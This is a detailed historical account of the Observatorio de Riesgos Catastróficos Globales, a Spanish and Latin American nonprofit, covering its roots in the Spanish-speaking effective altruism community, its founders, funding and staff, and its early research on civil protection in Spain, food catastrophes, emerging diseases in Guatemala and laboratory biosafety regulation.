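# The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales: its founding, funding and growth

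## The Observatorio and the Spanish-speaking network it came from

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG; in English, Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks) is a small nonprofit that tries to get governments in Spain and Latin America to prepare for global disasters. Its team started work in early 2023 as Riesgos Catastróficos Globales and took its present name later that year. The staff write reports and policy proposals on nuclear winter, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, and try to get officials to use them. In *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023*, Torres, Ulloa and colleagues (2023) call this work science diplomacy, by which they mean connecting researchers with decision-makers and turning research into proposals for government.

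ORCG covers a very large territory for its size. It counts 20 countries with some 680 million inhabitants: Spain, the 18 Spanish-speaking states of the Americas, and Brazil, which it includes for its cultural closeness and regional importance. *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* (Sevilla, García and colleagues, 2023), published by the two founders and their staff in March 2023, lists seven people, including a research affiliate and an intern, under a board of two.

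### Terms

ORCG defines a global catastrophic risk as a possible event that could do serious harm to human well-being across the world. Its *Latin America and the Management of Global Catastrophic Risks* gives a major volcanic eruption, a pandemic and a nuclear war as examples. Some researchers use a much stricter definition. Cremades (2026), presenting a survey of emerging dangers in the journal *One Earth*, set the threshold at roughly the death of a quarter of humanity, or severe disruption of systems on which everyone depends, such as food, energy or governance. COVID-19 easily fits ORCG's definition, but it killed well under one per cent of humanity, so it could meet the stricter one only through the disruption it caused. The looser definition probably suits an organization that has to talk to disaster-management offices, whose staff know pandemics and eruptions from experience.

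Existential risk is narrower than global catastrophic risk, covering only human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. A nuclear winter that starved two billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, while a pathogen that killed everyone would be both.

ORCG's founders came from effective altruism, which the movement's local group EA Barcelona describes as a philosophy, a research field and a global community that looks for the best ways to help others and puts them into practice. A follower with €1,000 to give would compare charities by how much good each can do with the money. The movement is interested in catastrophes for the same reason. If an event could kill billions, reducing its probability even slightly may do a great deal of good per euro.

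Three funding terms also help explain the organization's history. Runway is how many months an organization can operate on the money it has; Sevilla and colleagues had three months of it when they introduced the team. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project that lacks suitable legal status, and Riesgos Catastróficos Globales was looking for one in December 2022. A restricted grant is money that the recipient may spend only on the purpose the funder names. Such restrictions affected ORCG in November 2024, when it had funding for its AI work but Torres, García and Bas (2024), in *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind*, warned that most of its planned projects on pandemics, food and risk management would probably stall without new donations.

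### Scattered groups, then two coordinators

Effective altruism in Spain began with small groups that each relied on one or two organizers. *Reflections on EA Spain's First National Retreat* (Williams, Brennan and Lara, 2025) describes a Madrid group as one of the first known. Pablo Melchor and others launched it in 2018 with a community building grant, which the movement gives to local organizers. They held weekly activities and several larger events for twelve months, and about a dozen people attended a weekend retreat in 2019. Melchor then founded Ayuda Efectiva, the first Spanish platform for donations to charities with strong evidence behind them.

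Barcelona also had a small group at about the same time. *EA Barcelona*, a later account of that group's revival, reports that the Madrid circle was nicknamed "Jaime and the Pablos" and that neither group survived beyond 2020 as a coordinated local group, because of the pandemic, changes of direction and other factors.

There were efforts in Argentina too, and people tried to connect them with those elsewhere. The Argentine and Spanish groups merged their workspaces on Slack, a messaging service, and organizers from several countries occasionally met online. By the spring of 2021, the shared Slack group, Altruismo Eficaz y Racionalidad, was open to interested people from the whole Spanish-speaking world, according to *EA Updates for May 2021* (2021). Sevilla (2022) wrote in *The Spanish-Speaking Effective Altruism community is awesome*, "Nothing worked, not for long." Good people had joined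 anyway, including Melchor and García, but nobody had the job of looking after the community.

In the summer of 2021 Sandra Malagón and Laura González, with the community's backing, applied for a grant to do that job professionally. They got it, and Malagón worked on the community full-time and González part-time. By December 2022, Sevilla reported, they had run about 40 cohorts of an online introductory course in Spanish for some 150 people. The course led to university groups in Bogotá and Santiago. Two camps, in Mexico and Colombia, reached about 80 people, of whom about ten became highly engaged in the movement. Colombia, Mexico and Chile each had dedicated local leaders by then. González led a translation of the *EA Handbook*, the movement's introductory reader. Activity on the shared Slack had grown sevenfold since 2020.

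The camps appear to be the 2022 rounds of Carreras con Impacto ("Careers with Impact"), a program that scouts and mentors students and young professionals. Those rounds cost $90,000 in total. Sevilla credited them with leading about eight participants to change career or win grants, and about 25 students to join local or university groups. That is about $11,000 for each of those eight participants, if the organizers are right about what they would have done without the program.

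Mexico City was to be the hub. Malagón designed a residential fellowship there, which more than 80 people attended for varying periods between November 2022 and January 2023. It ended in the month of EAGx LatAm, the first major effective-altruism conference in Latin America. (EAGx is the label for conferences that local organizers run alongside EA Global, the movement's main series.)

Nearly all these figures come from Sevilla, who began the December 2022 post with the warning "fanboying and biased" and was a co-founder of one of the projects it praised. Attendance is easy to count, so there is little reason to doubt those figures. How engaged people became, and why, is harder to judge, and no outsider seems to have checked. But some of the groups produced work that others could see, such as the 13 projects submitted at a 40-person AI-safety hackathon that the Chilean organizers held in 2023.

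### What the new organization drew from the network

The founders of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales already had positions at English-speaking research organizations. Jaime Sevilla directed Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI, and was an affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Juan García managed research at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on how to feed people when harvests fail worldwide. They kept these posts while on the new organization's board.

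Its advisers came to it by similar routes. Ángela Aristizábal had built up the community in Colombia and run a program there for young professionals before she moved to the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a university in Mexico City. Clarissa Ríos Rojas worked at CSER and had written with García before. *Construcción de una interfaz ciencia-política para abordar la Gobernanza Global* (Ríos Rojas, Payne and colleagues), a report whose eleven authors include them both, covers how scientists and policymakers could work together on global catastrophic and existential risks. The Spanish text that CSER hosts was produced by an online document translator, and its title page gives the first name "Adán" to someone with the British surname Fysh. Readers in Latin American ministries had little better available, and the founders wanted to fill that gap.

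Riesgos Catastróficos Globales seems to have filled its board and advisory posts from the network but recruited much of its staff from outside it. It advertised its openings in December 2022 on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Claudette Salinas, who co-led the Mexican community, joined as the research affiliate. For the rest of the team, Sevilla and colleagues describe careers in geology, food engineering, public law, business administration and security studies, and mention no earlier ties to effective altruism, though some may have had them. The organization certainly looked outside the network for contacts with government, hiring a lawyer with eleven years in the Colombian public sector.

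In May 2022, before it had this team, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales invited Spanish-speaking experts to join a looser network. Membership was free and required an application and a conversation. The organization also took offers from volunteers.

By August 2023 the larger funding applications had failed, and Riesgos Catastróficos Globales told readers of the EA Forum that only donations from private individuals were keeping it going. At least one later donor explains on a donation page, *Join Tessa to support Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG)*, that she decided to give after reading the 2023 recap on the Forum.

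The forum's readers also gave the team attention and some unpaid help. When the team introduced itself, one commenter, Haydn Belfield, wrote that he would fund it if he were a serious funder. Another, Vasco Grilo, replied within a week with a ranking of the Latin American countries where protection against a collapse of harvests would matter most, and refined it by the end of the month. The response was still modest. Sevilla's celebration of the community received 382 points in readers' votes, and the new team's introduction received 74.

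### After the coordinators left

Malagón resigned as coordinator in early February 2023, and González also stepped down, to concentrate on other projects. Torres and colleagues date the emergence of ORCG to the same month. ORCG thus drew its founders, advisers and first readers from the network when it was most active, and started work just as the people who ran the network were stepping down.

By June 2023, Sevilla no longer saw an integrated community, as he had six months earlier, but a set of independent projects that nobody was steering. Some had a lot of momentum and others were languishing. Activity on the shared Slack had stopped growing around when Malagón left. Sevilla was cautious about naming a cause because the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, had shaken the whole movement in the preceding months.

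The projects mostly continued. Ayuda Efectiva, which had by then raised more than $1 million for charities, also supported some of the shared infrastructure, such as by maintaining a Spanish newsletter and helping with the Slack workspace. Malagón continued Carreras con Impacto and received a planning grant from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, to develop a version about global catastrophic risks. If it worked, ORCG would have more trained people to hire. González joined Melchor and Pablo Stafforini, a long-standing member of the movement, in a podcast called *La bisagra de la historia* ("The hinge of history"). The podcast's launch appeared on the EA Forum in May 2024, and twelve days later Malagón posted reflections there on a first conference on global catastrophic risks for Spanish speakers.

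A salaried team with its own board could cope with losing the coordinators better than a student group could. Its loss is harder to measure, because nobody was now responsible for guiding promising people from an introductory course to a camp and then to a job.

Spain's local groups have since recovered somewhat. Melanie Brennan and Pablo Rosado relaunched the Barcelona group in 2023, and new organizers revived the Madrid one in 2024. In 2025 the two groups held a joint weekend that its organizers called the first national retreat. It drew 35 applications and 22 participants, who rated it 8.6 out of 10 on average. Williams and colleagues write that the three slots they set aside for one-to-one conversations were too many, because too few participants worked on the same problem and some did not work on any of the movement's causes. They judge effective altruism to be much less established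 in Spain than in France or Germany, and attribute this to language, culture and lower investment by the movement's big funders.

Latin America has had more events. Mexico City hosted an EAGx conference in 2025, and applications opened for another in 2026. Organizers in Santiago ran a smaller "summit" in 2025, and those in Bogotá took applications for one that autumn. *EA Summit*, the announcement for Buenos Aires, gives the date as 29 August 2026. In 2025 Melchor published *Altruismo Racional*, which Williams and colleagues describe as the first book on the movement's classic ideas originally written in Spanish.

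Much of the newer activity is about AI alone. LANAIS, a Latin American network for AI safety, launched in June 2025 because its founders found the region's efforts isolated and underfunded, much as Sevilla had found the wider community before 2021. A Spanish-speaking AI-safety community announced its first in-person meeting for April 2026 in Madrid. The most useful outside view is *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* (2026), in which the Brazilian researcher Egerton Neto maps who works on catastrophic risk from AI in the region. Neto finds the largest group in Buenos Aires, with a couple of hundred members, and lists ORCG among the small but growing organizations, noting that it studies Latin America from Spain. Two of the best-known training programs, Condor Camp, founded by Brazilians, and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, had already closed. Neto dates the oldest of the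 region's efforts to 2022, after Riesgos Catastróficos Globales had announced its website in September 2021.

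## Testing the idea in Spain and building a team

Two months after announcing the website, the founders published their first work, *Protección Civil y gestión de catástrofes en España* (Sevilla Molina, García Martínez and Aristizábal, 2021). (The first two are Jaime Sevilla and Juan García under their full surnames.) It describes how Spain prepares for emergencies, including which dangers officials plan for and why. COVID-19 had reminded Spain of the value of preparation, and the founders hoped their description would later help people propose improvements.

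### Six interviews on civil protection

The authors interviewed six officials, two from each level of government, in the National Civil Protection System, which brings together the public bodies that respond to fires, floods and other emergencies. At the national level they spoke to Leonardo Marcos González, who ran the coordinating directorate in the Interior Ministry, and Lieutenant Colonel Juan Esteban Rodas of the Unidad Militar de Emergencias (UME), a permanent military force for disasters. The other four headed civil protection or emergency services in the Madrid region, Andalusia, and the cities of Madrid and Seville. In an English summary for the EA Forum, Sevilla, García and Aristizábal counted six directors, but Rodas was a UME officer, not its head. They also warned readers that they were not experts in law or civil protection, though civil-protection staff had helped them correct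 mistakes.

Spain's 2015 civil-protection law specifies the risks for which the authorities must write special plans. The natural risks include forest fires, severe weather, floods and volcanic eruptions. The technological risks include accidents at nuclear plants, industrial accidents, air crashes and war. The national directorate writes a plan for each risk, and every region must write its own version, even for risks that seldom occur there. Towns with more than 20,000 inhabitants must also have an emergency plan. In December 2020, the national government approved a general plan for emergencies that no special plan covers, such as a pandemic. During such an emergency, a committee of the bodies involved meets to coordinate the response.

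Sevilla Molina and colleagues could not work out the reasoning behind the list. Marcos González told them that it contained the most important risks by frequency. Fires and floods fit that description, but the most recent precedent for a tsunami in Spain is centuries old. Agustín Muñoz Martín, who headed civil protection in Andalusia, cited the eighteenth-century Lisbon earthquake as a reason to prepare for one, but his office was working on a tsunami plan mainly because the rules required it. The researchers also got the impression that Spain writes many of its plans, including this one, because other countries are writing them. This was fairly encouraging for people who wanted governments to plan for nuclear winter, because it meant that a rare catastrophe could get onto the list and officials would then work on it even if they had never seen one.

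When a forum reader asked how open the officials were to planning for global catastrophic risks, Sevilla answered, as a personal opinion, that Spanish civil protection would not at that time consider a plan for any specific one. The officials cared a great deal about resilience and wanted to improve their general ability to respond, but they thought advance planning was nearly useless for events that do not recur and had "no patience for hypotheticals". Even a willing national official could do little, because adding a risk to the list meant amending the law. They would handle a solar storm, which could knock out power grids, under the general plan. At least one senior official thought a specific plan for solar storms was possible, but only as part of a coordinated European response.

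The interviews support much of this. Rodas explained that the UME plans its whole year in advance, so without more money any new priority would displace an existing one. Francisco Manuel Pérez Costa, the head of civil protection in Seville, said that Spanish authorities had historically written emergency plans only after a catastrophe, though this seemed to be improving. His city had recently activated its municipal plan for a heat wave and for COVID-19, but had no specific plan for either.

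"No patience" still seems a little harsh. Marcos González estimated that about two-thirds of his directorate's effort went into prevention and planning, with the rest split evenly between response and recovery. He brought up solar storms himself, and his staff were studying disasters that set off others, such as the tsunami that led to the Fukushima nuclear accident. The officials planned a lot, but mostly for events that had already happened to them or to another country. The six interviews were also all within one system, so they left out a large part of the Spanish state. The researchers could not get an interview with the health ministry's alert center, which was responsible for spotting pandemics, and Sevilla acknowledged that the national security system might think differently.

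COVID-19 had already shown the limits of relying on general capacity. By Sevilla's account, civil protection did almost nothing until the government declared a state of alarm in March 2020, and then responded promptly and well. Committees at every level brought in health specialists and other experts, but nobody had worked out beforehand which experts to call. The UME had no training or expertise in pandemics, and it was ordered to keep disinfecting hospitals and public places even after it was obvious that the virus spread through the air.

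Regions and cities had more freedom than the national directorate. Andalusia had written its own plan for pollution of its coast, and the Madrid region had drawn up plans for pandemics and terrorist attacks in response to crises. The authors had a good reception from all six officials and found civil-protection staff very open to working with outsiders. A city or region was therefore a sensible place for a small group to look for a first partner.

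### The Madrid agreement and the expert network

The partner was Madrid's city hall. Enrique López Ventura, its director of emergencies and civil protection, had told the interviewers that his services were good at reacting but needed to plan further ahead. He said the difficulty in an unfamiliar emergency was knowing which resources to send and which experts to involve, and gave the importance of funeral homes during the pandemic as an example. The city had already hired the consultancy Atos to survey its emergency resources and update its general plan, and Sevilla wrote that the city wanted better maps of who knew what.

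In its recruitment call of December 2022, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales reported that its work in Spain had led to a collaboration agreement with the city. It described the agreement in half a sentence, without giving the date or saying what either side had promised. One guess is that the agreement covered mapping expertise, which would have been an obvious subject. Torres and colleagues do not mention the agreement in their list of the organization's work in 2023, and ORCG does not mention it in its recap of 2024. The agreement reasonably suggests goodwill from the city, but there is no evidence that it changed a plan or a budget.

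The network of experts addressed the same need. In its May 2022 call, *Estamos expandiendo nuestra red de expert@s en riesgos*, the organization sought Spanish speakers who worked on biological risks, extreme climate change, nuclear risk, new technologies or related subjects. They would support researchers, officials and other professionals trying to foresee or prevent global catastrophes. An official in López Ventura's position could in principle have used such a list in the first week of an emergency. It is not known whether anyone did, and the network, like the agreement, is missing from both recaps.

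The pilot gave the founders a usable picture of Spain's system and some contacts, but they could not point to any resulting change in policy. They decided to expand anyway, mostly into other countries.

### Hiring in eleven weeks

On 15 December 2022 Riesgos Catastróficos Globales advertised for researchers, managers, operations staff and "scientific diplomats", who would build ties with public bodies. Candidates had about a week to apply. In the same call, the organization named Mexico, Colombia and Chile as its next priorities and asked for help finding a fiscal sponsor and $733,000 for 2023. Sevilla was particularly interested in food, disease and AI, which became the new team's first three priorities. The organization later added a fourth line of work, improving risk-management systems.

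Sevilla and colleagues introduced the team on 3 March 2023, eleven weeks after the advertisement.

| Name | Role in March 2023 | Country | Training and earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jorge Torres | Project coordinator | Colombia | Geologist with a master's in earth sciences; five years in geoscience and research projects |
| Andrea Castillo | Operations manager | Colombia | Business administrator and finance specialist; more than ten years in various industries |
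| Mónica Ulloa | Policy transfer officer | Colombia | Anthropologist with a master's in social studies of science; environmental and social impact studies |
| Daniela Tiznado | Policy transfer officer | Mexico | Food engineer; projects on new food technologies |
| Roberto Tinoco | Science diplomat | Colombia | Lawyer with master's degrees in public law and administration; trade, foreign relations, security and defence in the public sector |
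| Claudette Salinas | Governance research affiliate | Mexico | Lawyer; civil-society organizations and consulting for the United Nations Foundation |
| Guillem Bas | Intern | Spain | International relations, with a master's in security and technology; think tanks |

Four of the seven were Colombian, two Mexican and one Spanish. None was Chilean, though Chile was a named priority. The staff reported to the two founders, who made up the board. Aristizábal, now an adviser, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford when the three wrote the 2021 report.

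### Two names and a late birthday

ORCG gives its founding date as February 2023, although by then its founders had published a report, built a website, called for experts and signed an agreement with a capital city. Torres and colleagues don't explain the date. Most likely, the organization counts from when it had a staff, since Sevilla called the Spanish work a pilot program in the recruitment call. Torres and colleagues also exclude the earlier work, counting nine months of activity up to December 2023 and leaving the 2021 report out of the four reports they list.

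*Transforming risk management*, a page by the Global Challenges Foundation, also gives the February date and describes ORCG in almost the same words ORCG uses for itself. The foundation's executive director had given an interview for the ORCG report presented on that page, so the foundation was probably repeating what ORCG had told it.

The name changed in the second half of 2023. In August the team was still raising money as Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, and the recap of 14 December is the earliest known post under the present name. The website's address changed later. On GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the EA Forum, the posts of December 2023 and January 2024 link to the old address, riesgoscatastroficosglobales.com, and the recap of December 2024 links to orcg.info. ORCG gave no reason for the change of name in the recap. The old name may have been too generic, since it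 is Spanish for "global catastrophic risks" and made the organization hard to tell from its subject.

### The staff and legal form up to 2026

ORCG has not published a staff list for every year, but the signatures on its posts are a rough guide and suggest a fairly stable core. The original team had seven people and began with three months of funding. Four of them, Torres, Ulloa, Tinoco and Bas, signed an emergency appeal that GreaterWrong dates to 30 April 2025.

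Others seem to have left or stepped back. Tiznado did not sign the 2023 recap, which had seven authors. Salinas signed a report on Latin America in January 2024, but none of the four later posts on Bas's EA Forum profile. Castillo's name does not appear on research posts, but she ran operations, so this is weak evidence that she left or stepped back. Michelle Bruno probably joined, since she signed both a 2023 report on infectious disease in Guatemala and the 2025 appeal. Paulina Paiz and Alonso Flores also signed the Guatemala report, perhaps as outside contributors. ORCG advertised for more people in February 2024 but published no list of those it hired.

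The two founders' roles diverged. Sevilla signed that advertisement but not the funding appeal of November 2024, the recap a month later or the emergency appeal. The nonprofit Catalyze Impact introduced him as a co-founder of both Epoch and ORCG when it announced *Q&A with Jaime Sevilla on founding Epoch AI*, and Epoch AI listed him as its executive director in April 2026. García became more prominent at ORCG, which called him "our director" in its recap of 2024 when describing his interview with the Colombian newspaper *El Tiempo*. No later director is known, and it is unclear whether the two still make up the board.

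In mid-2026 the forum still listed Bas, the 2023 intern, as ORCG's AI policy lead, and Ulloa's profile gave her job as policy transfer professional, though people often forget to update such profiles. ORCG had warned in its emergency appeal that all its projects outside AI might end, which would have put several of these jobs at risk. The AI work had firmer support. In October 2024 the foundation Good Ventures, in *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*, recorded a two-year grant for AI Risk Explorer, a website on dangers from AI. If the two years ran from the award, the money lasted until about October 2026.

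The organization found the fiscal sponsor it had been looking for. A donation page, *Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG)*, describes it as a project of the Players Philanthropy Fund, a charitable trust in the American state of Maryland. Gifts qualify for a tax deduction in the United States, and the team could accept them without first founding its own charity. The organization advises governments in Spain and Latin America, but its legal home was in the United States. The page still uses the old name, and ORCG may have made other arrangements since.

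### Generalists, distance and part-time founders

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales hired people who could talk to officials or run projects, and expected them to learn about catastrophes on the job. The clearest exception was Tiznado, a food engineer, because food was one of the organization's three starting priorities. The other two were disease and AI, but nobody on the team had trained in epidemiology or computer science. In 2023 the organization told a prospective funder on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, that its internal training had enabled staff with little exposure to the field to contribute to high-quality reports within a couple of months. The team made a similar claim in its August 2023 appeal and added that its staff could hardly have gained this expertise elsewhere.

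Both statements come from requests for money. The better evidence is that specialized journals had accepted three of the team's papers by December 2023, and that Bas went from intern to head of AI policy. In the same Manifund exchange, the team credited collaboration with experts from ALLFED and Epoch for its reports on food and AI. The generalists thus relied on specialists from the founders' own employers, which is a sensible and inexpensive arrangement as long as the employers are willing. The founders had no such employer for work on disease.

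There was a good case for hiring this way. Spanish-speaking experts on global catastrophic risk were scarce, and the organization described itself as the only one training them. The 2021 interviews had also shown that the main obstacles in government were legal lists, annual plans and tight budgets, which a public-sector lawyer knows more about than a climate modeller does. The weakness is that officials may ask technical questions. López Ventura and the director of emergencies for the Madrid region had both risen through the fire service, and people with that background would probably notice if an adviser had learned the subject in two months.

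Working remotely let the organization recruit in three countries. It told its Manifund correspondent that the mix of countries had particularly helped with bodies that wanted views from the Global South, such as the United Nations. The mix was less useful for local knowledge, since the first national reports on food and disease concerned Argentina and Guatemala and none of the seven came from either country. In Spain the founders had spoken to six officials before suggesting anything. A remote team could do the same by video, but it would find it harder to make informal contacts who might mention that a ministry is about to revise a plan.

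The founders' other jobs were probably the tightest limit on the team's growth. Joel, a regrantor (someone who awards grants from a Manifund budget at their own discretion), wrote in Manifund's *Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* that the senior staff were what excited him. He had worked a little with García, whom he found clear-thinking and resistant to groupthink, and Epoch had impressed him. He suspected that training junior staff might be worth more than the projects themselves, and asked whether the two men were giving time to it. The team replied that both were actively mentoring, and that their limited time left it little capacity to grow.

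Without those jobs, the project would have had less expertise and less credibility with funders like Joel. But every new employee needed hours from the same two people, who were also the entire board. They set the direction, trained the staff and supervised the work. Two of the organization's main partners were also their employers. An outside board member would have cost nothing and could have asked, for instance, what had happened to the agreement with Madrid.

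## Choosing which risks to study

The founders had settled on food, disease and AI before they had a staff. About a year later, ORCG described a more formal method in its theory of change, a Spanish document explaining how its activities should lead to the results it wants. Under this method, the staff compare countries' advantages and weaknesses with decision matrices, consult experts, and look for political will when they meet officials. The document contains no scores, so it is hard to tell how much the matrices affected the decisions. They probably helped more in choosing countries than risks.

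### The reasons given in 2023

In an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario, soot or ash from a nuclear war, a very large eruption or an asteroid impact would block sunlight around the world. Harvests would collapse and billions of people could starve. ORCG's case for working on food was that a few southern countries, including Argentina and Uruguay, would keep fairly good conditions for feeding their people, according to 2022 modelling by Xia and colleagues. A plan in those countries could protect the local population and produce a surplus for countries in a worse position. The team considered growing more seaweed, moving and expanding crops, and building greenhouses quickly, which all came from a list of recommendations for the United States.

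Vasco Grilo, the forum reader who replied to the team's introduction with a country ranking, used a different measure. He estimated how much humanity's long-term prospects would improve if a country completely prevented its own food shocks. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico were the top three in Latin America at all six levels of severity he considered. He then weighted each level by its likelihood and combined them, since a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the air is much less likely than one that produced 30 million.

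This supported the choice of Argentina but not of Uruguay. Population is probably part of the reason, because Mexico has well over thirty times as many people to protect as Uruguay. The two approaches also measure different things. A country that can feed itself has the best chance of carrying out a plan, but more lives may be at stake in a large country that cannot. ORCG started with Argentina, which did well on both measures, and did not propose a project on Brazil until 2025.

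The team wanted better disease detection. The Global Health Security Index, an international comparison of countries' readiness for epidemics, had identified prevention and detection as priorities for Latin America. The region was also a likely place for a new disease to start, so early detection there could help the whole world. ORCG cited research that puts Central and South America among the main areas where new infections could pass from animals to people. It also cited work that found the greatest variety of such viruses in wild mammals along the Caribbean coast.

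Spain was the obvious country for AI because it was to be a testing ground for the European Union's AI rules, and the team thought it could connect Spanish officials with foreign experts. Spain also held the presidency of the EU Council in the second half of 2023, when governments and the European Parliament were finishing the AI Act. Proposals for the Act had to arrive within months, which made this a much shorter opportunity than the other two. Argentina's climate, for example, would still be favourable in ten years.

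The team began with food, the only subject it could then afford to study. It called its three priorities provisional and promised to review them, but kept all three when it added risk management as a fourth.

### From a report to a changed plan

ORCG's theory of change has five steps. The staff first use a political opening to get a risk onto an institution's agenda. They then help officials understand it, since many have never heard of the idea of a global catastrophic risk. Next, the government writes the risk and ORCG's proposals into a law, a national plan or a strategy. It must then carry these measures out, and ORCG intends to follow up and press it to do so. Finally, other countries copy the policy.

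ORCG hopes that its academic papers will add to knowledge, draw young researchers into the field and make its staff more credible to officials. It writes long reports mainly to help its own team learn a new subject, then condenses them into short policy briefs for decision-makers. It then shares the findings in workshops and presentations with people who might use them.

ORCG also argues that this work needs a regional organization. Proposals have to fit a country's institutions and resources, and people who want officials to listen must first gain their trust. Most groups working on these risks are in English-speaking countries or in central and northern Europe, so a new one in Latin America or Spain should find more untapped opportunities. This is reasonable, but ORCG also infers from the number of openings it found in nine months that many more probably exist almost everywhere. That goes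 further than its evidence, because a team looking for openings will naturally report a lot of them.

The fourth step, turning a written plan into action, is the weakest. ORCG calls follow-up essential, but almost all the products it lists serve the first three steps. Only the workshops come close to helping an official carry out a plan. The fourth step also takes years and depends on things a small nonprofit does not control, such as budgets, elections and staff turnover in ministries.

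The two main successes in the theory of change are only at the third step or just before it. One is a chapter on extreme food catastrophes in a working manual for Argentina's disaster plan, and the other is a set of proposals that, according to ORCG, EU legislators adopted. The fifth step depends on the fourth, because governments are more likely to copy a policy that another country has tried.

### New diseases in Guatemala

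The team turned to studying disease in mid-2023. It reviewed the scientific literature and interviewed 14 people for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Proposals for the Prevention and Detection of Emerging Infectious Diseases in Guatemala* (2023). Emerging infectious diseases are those that have become more common in the past two decades or threaten to do so soon. About 60 per cent of those that emerged in recent decades came from animals.

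Guatemala has tropical forest, varied wildlife and fast-growing towns close together. Its public spending on health was also low in 2022, at €82 per person compared with €634 in Costa Rica, according to Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. On the Global Health Security Index, Guatemala scored 29.1 out of 100, against a world average of 38.9. It received full marks for its epidemiology workforce but zero for laboratory supplies and for investigating individual cases, so it seemed to need equipment and organization more than experts.

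The team set eight objectives in order of priority, four for prevention and four for detection. To prevent outbreaks, it wanted better sanitation, less illegal wildlife trade, less deforestation and an end to the overuse of antibiotics in farm animals. To detect them, it recommended closer coordination between the human and animal health services, regular testing of high-risk groups, open data, and tools such as genetic sequencing.

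Some of the evidence is strong but has little to do with global catastrophe. In the village of La Brea, a project from 2001 to 2008 covered cracked walls and dirt floors and moved chickens into outdoor wire coops. Infestation with the insect that spreads Chagas disease fell from 41.8 per cent in 2001 to 2.2 per cent in 2022. This is an impressive result for a cheap measure, but Chagas disease spreads mainly through insects in poor housing and is very unlikely to cause a pandemic.

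The team called its proposals affordable for Guatemala but supported this with worldwide figures. One study it cited estimated that similar preventive measures would cost $22 billion to $31 billion a year, compared with roughly $5 trillion in losses from COVID-19 in 2020. This is a good argument for the world as a whole to pay. But Guatemala would bear local costs for a benefit that mostly goes to other countries, and its finance minister would want to know what the program did for Guatemala.

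Alex Demarsh, a researcher at the disease-tracking company BlueDot, had seen this problem and advised the team to link its proposals to economic productivity and the population's health, with less emphasis on pandemic risk. He also thought that sequencing all the genetic material in a sample was complicated and expensive, and that testing high-risk groups with simpler methods would be more efficient. In March, the team had hoped to promote this kind of sequencing in wastewater. Its final proposals included both testing of high-risk groups and sequencing technology.

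Other interviewees questioned the approach. Ediner Fuentes, a consultant in agriculture and biotechnology, thought research should focus on the areas of highest risk, regardless of national borders. He thought Guatemala could be a good option if the team did choose one country, because lessons there might apply to others with similar administrations. He also preferred spreading methods that had already worked in the region to writing another analysis. Daniela Ochaita, a social scientist at the Universidad del Valle de Guatemala, warned that indigenous ceremonies in caves would continue whatever outsiders recommended, so people needed advice in their own languages on how to hold them safely.

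Only two of the 14 interviewees worked for Guatemalan public bodies. One was an epidemiologist at the agriculture ministry and the other worked for the council that manages protected areas. Nobody from the health ministry was interviewed, although that ministry would have to do much of the work. The founders had met the same obstacle in Spain. The team later presented the Guatemala report, but there is no sign that the government adopted any of it.

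### High-containment laboratories

A laboratory accident could also start a pandemic. In 2023, Ulloa, Torres and colleagues used public documents to study this risk in *Biosafety in BSL-3, BSL-3+ and BSL-4 Laboratories*. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4. Level 3 is for agents that can spread through the air and kill, but for which treatments exist. Level 4 is for lethal agents with no known vaccine or therapy. Some laboratories call themselves "3+" because they take extra precautions for especially risky experiments, but no international standard defines the term.

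The ORCG team started with a worldwide register from King's College London, which in early 2023 listed 69 level-4 laboratories, 51 of them operating. The only one listed in South America was still being planned, in Brazil. The team found two more, one in Argentina and one in Brazil. It also added a level-3+ laboratory in Mexico to the four that the register listed in Brazil and Argentina, for a total of five, but ORCG's theory of change gives the number of level-3+ laboratories as four, alongside 37 at level 3. The team acknowledged that its sources often conflicted and that it might have missed some laboratories.

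The extra Brazilian laboratory in the level-4 count specializes in foot-and-mouth disease, which devastates cattle but rarely infects people, so it may need strict containment mainly to protect farming. In its later regional report, ORCG wrote that Brazil and Argentina have level-4 laboratories whose pathogens could cause a pandemic if they escaped. That may be true of some of these laboratories, but the count alone does not establish it.

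The findings on regulation are more useful. The authors looked for the rules in six countries and found a clear, central set only in Colombia, where the health ministry had issued general guidelines in 2022. Mexico had 32 official standards but no clear information about who supervised laboratories or what to do after an accident. According to an American review from 2011, nobody in Brazil was responsible for university laboratories unless they worked with genetically modified organisms. The authors could not find an official list of laboratories in Argentina or detailed official rules for Panama. Officials may have rules that they do not put online, and telephoning the ministries might have settled some of these points.

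*Biosafety in BSL-3, BSL-3+ and BSL-4 Laboratories* ends by proposing that each country have one set of rules, reviewed every three to five years or after a crisis, and that each laboratory have a risk-management team. It also proposes that staff be able to report accidents anonymously and without punishment. One forum reader particularly liked this last idea but noted that punishing malpractice leads people to hide their mistakes, while never punishing it gives them less reason to be careful. The reader thought it better to err on the side of encouraging reports.

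The Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture (IICA) lists the study on one of its online platforms, so someone outside effective altruism noticed it, but a listing is weak evidence that anyone used it.

### The survey in nine countries

In 2024 ORCG surveyed biosafety professionals in nine Latin American countries about their needs. Their top priorities were training and stronger regulation, according to the organization's yearly recap (ORCG, 2024). They complained of too little money, government support and continuing education. ORCG recommended training that tests practical competence, more international collaboration and more investment. It prepared an academic article on training and planned to include the survey results in an international research agenda for biosafety.

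In the recap, ORCG did not give the number of respondents or explain how it had found them. Nine countries could mean 30 people or several hundred, and 30 would be too few to compare countries. The result is also unsurprising, since people who work in biosafety will usually favour more money and training for it. But their call for stronger regulation is more convincing, because it matches the gaps that Ulloa and Torres had identified from documents.

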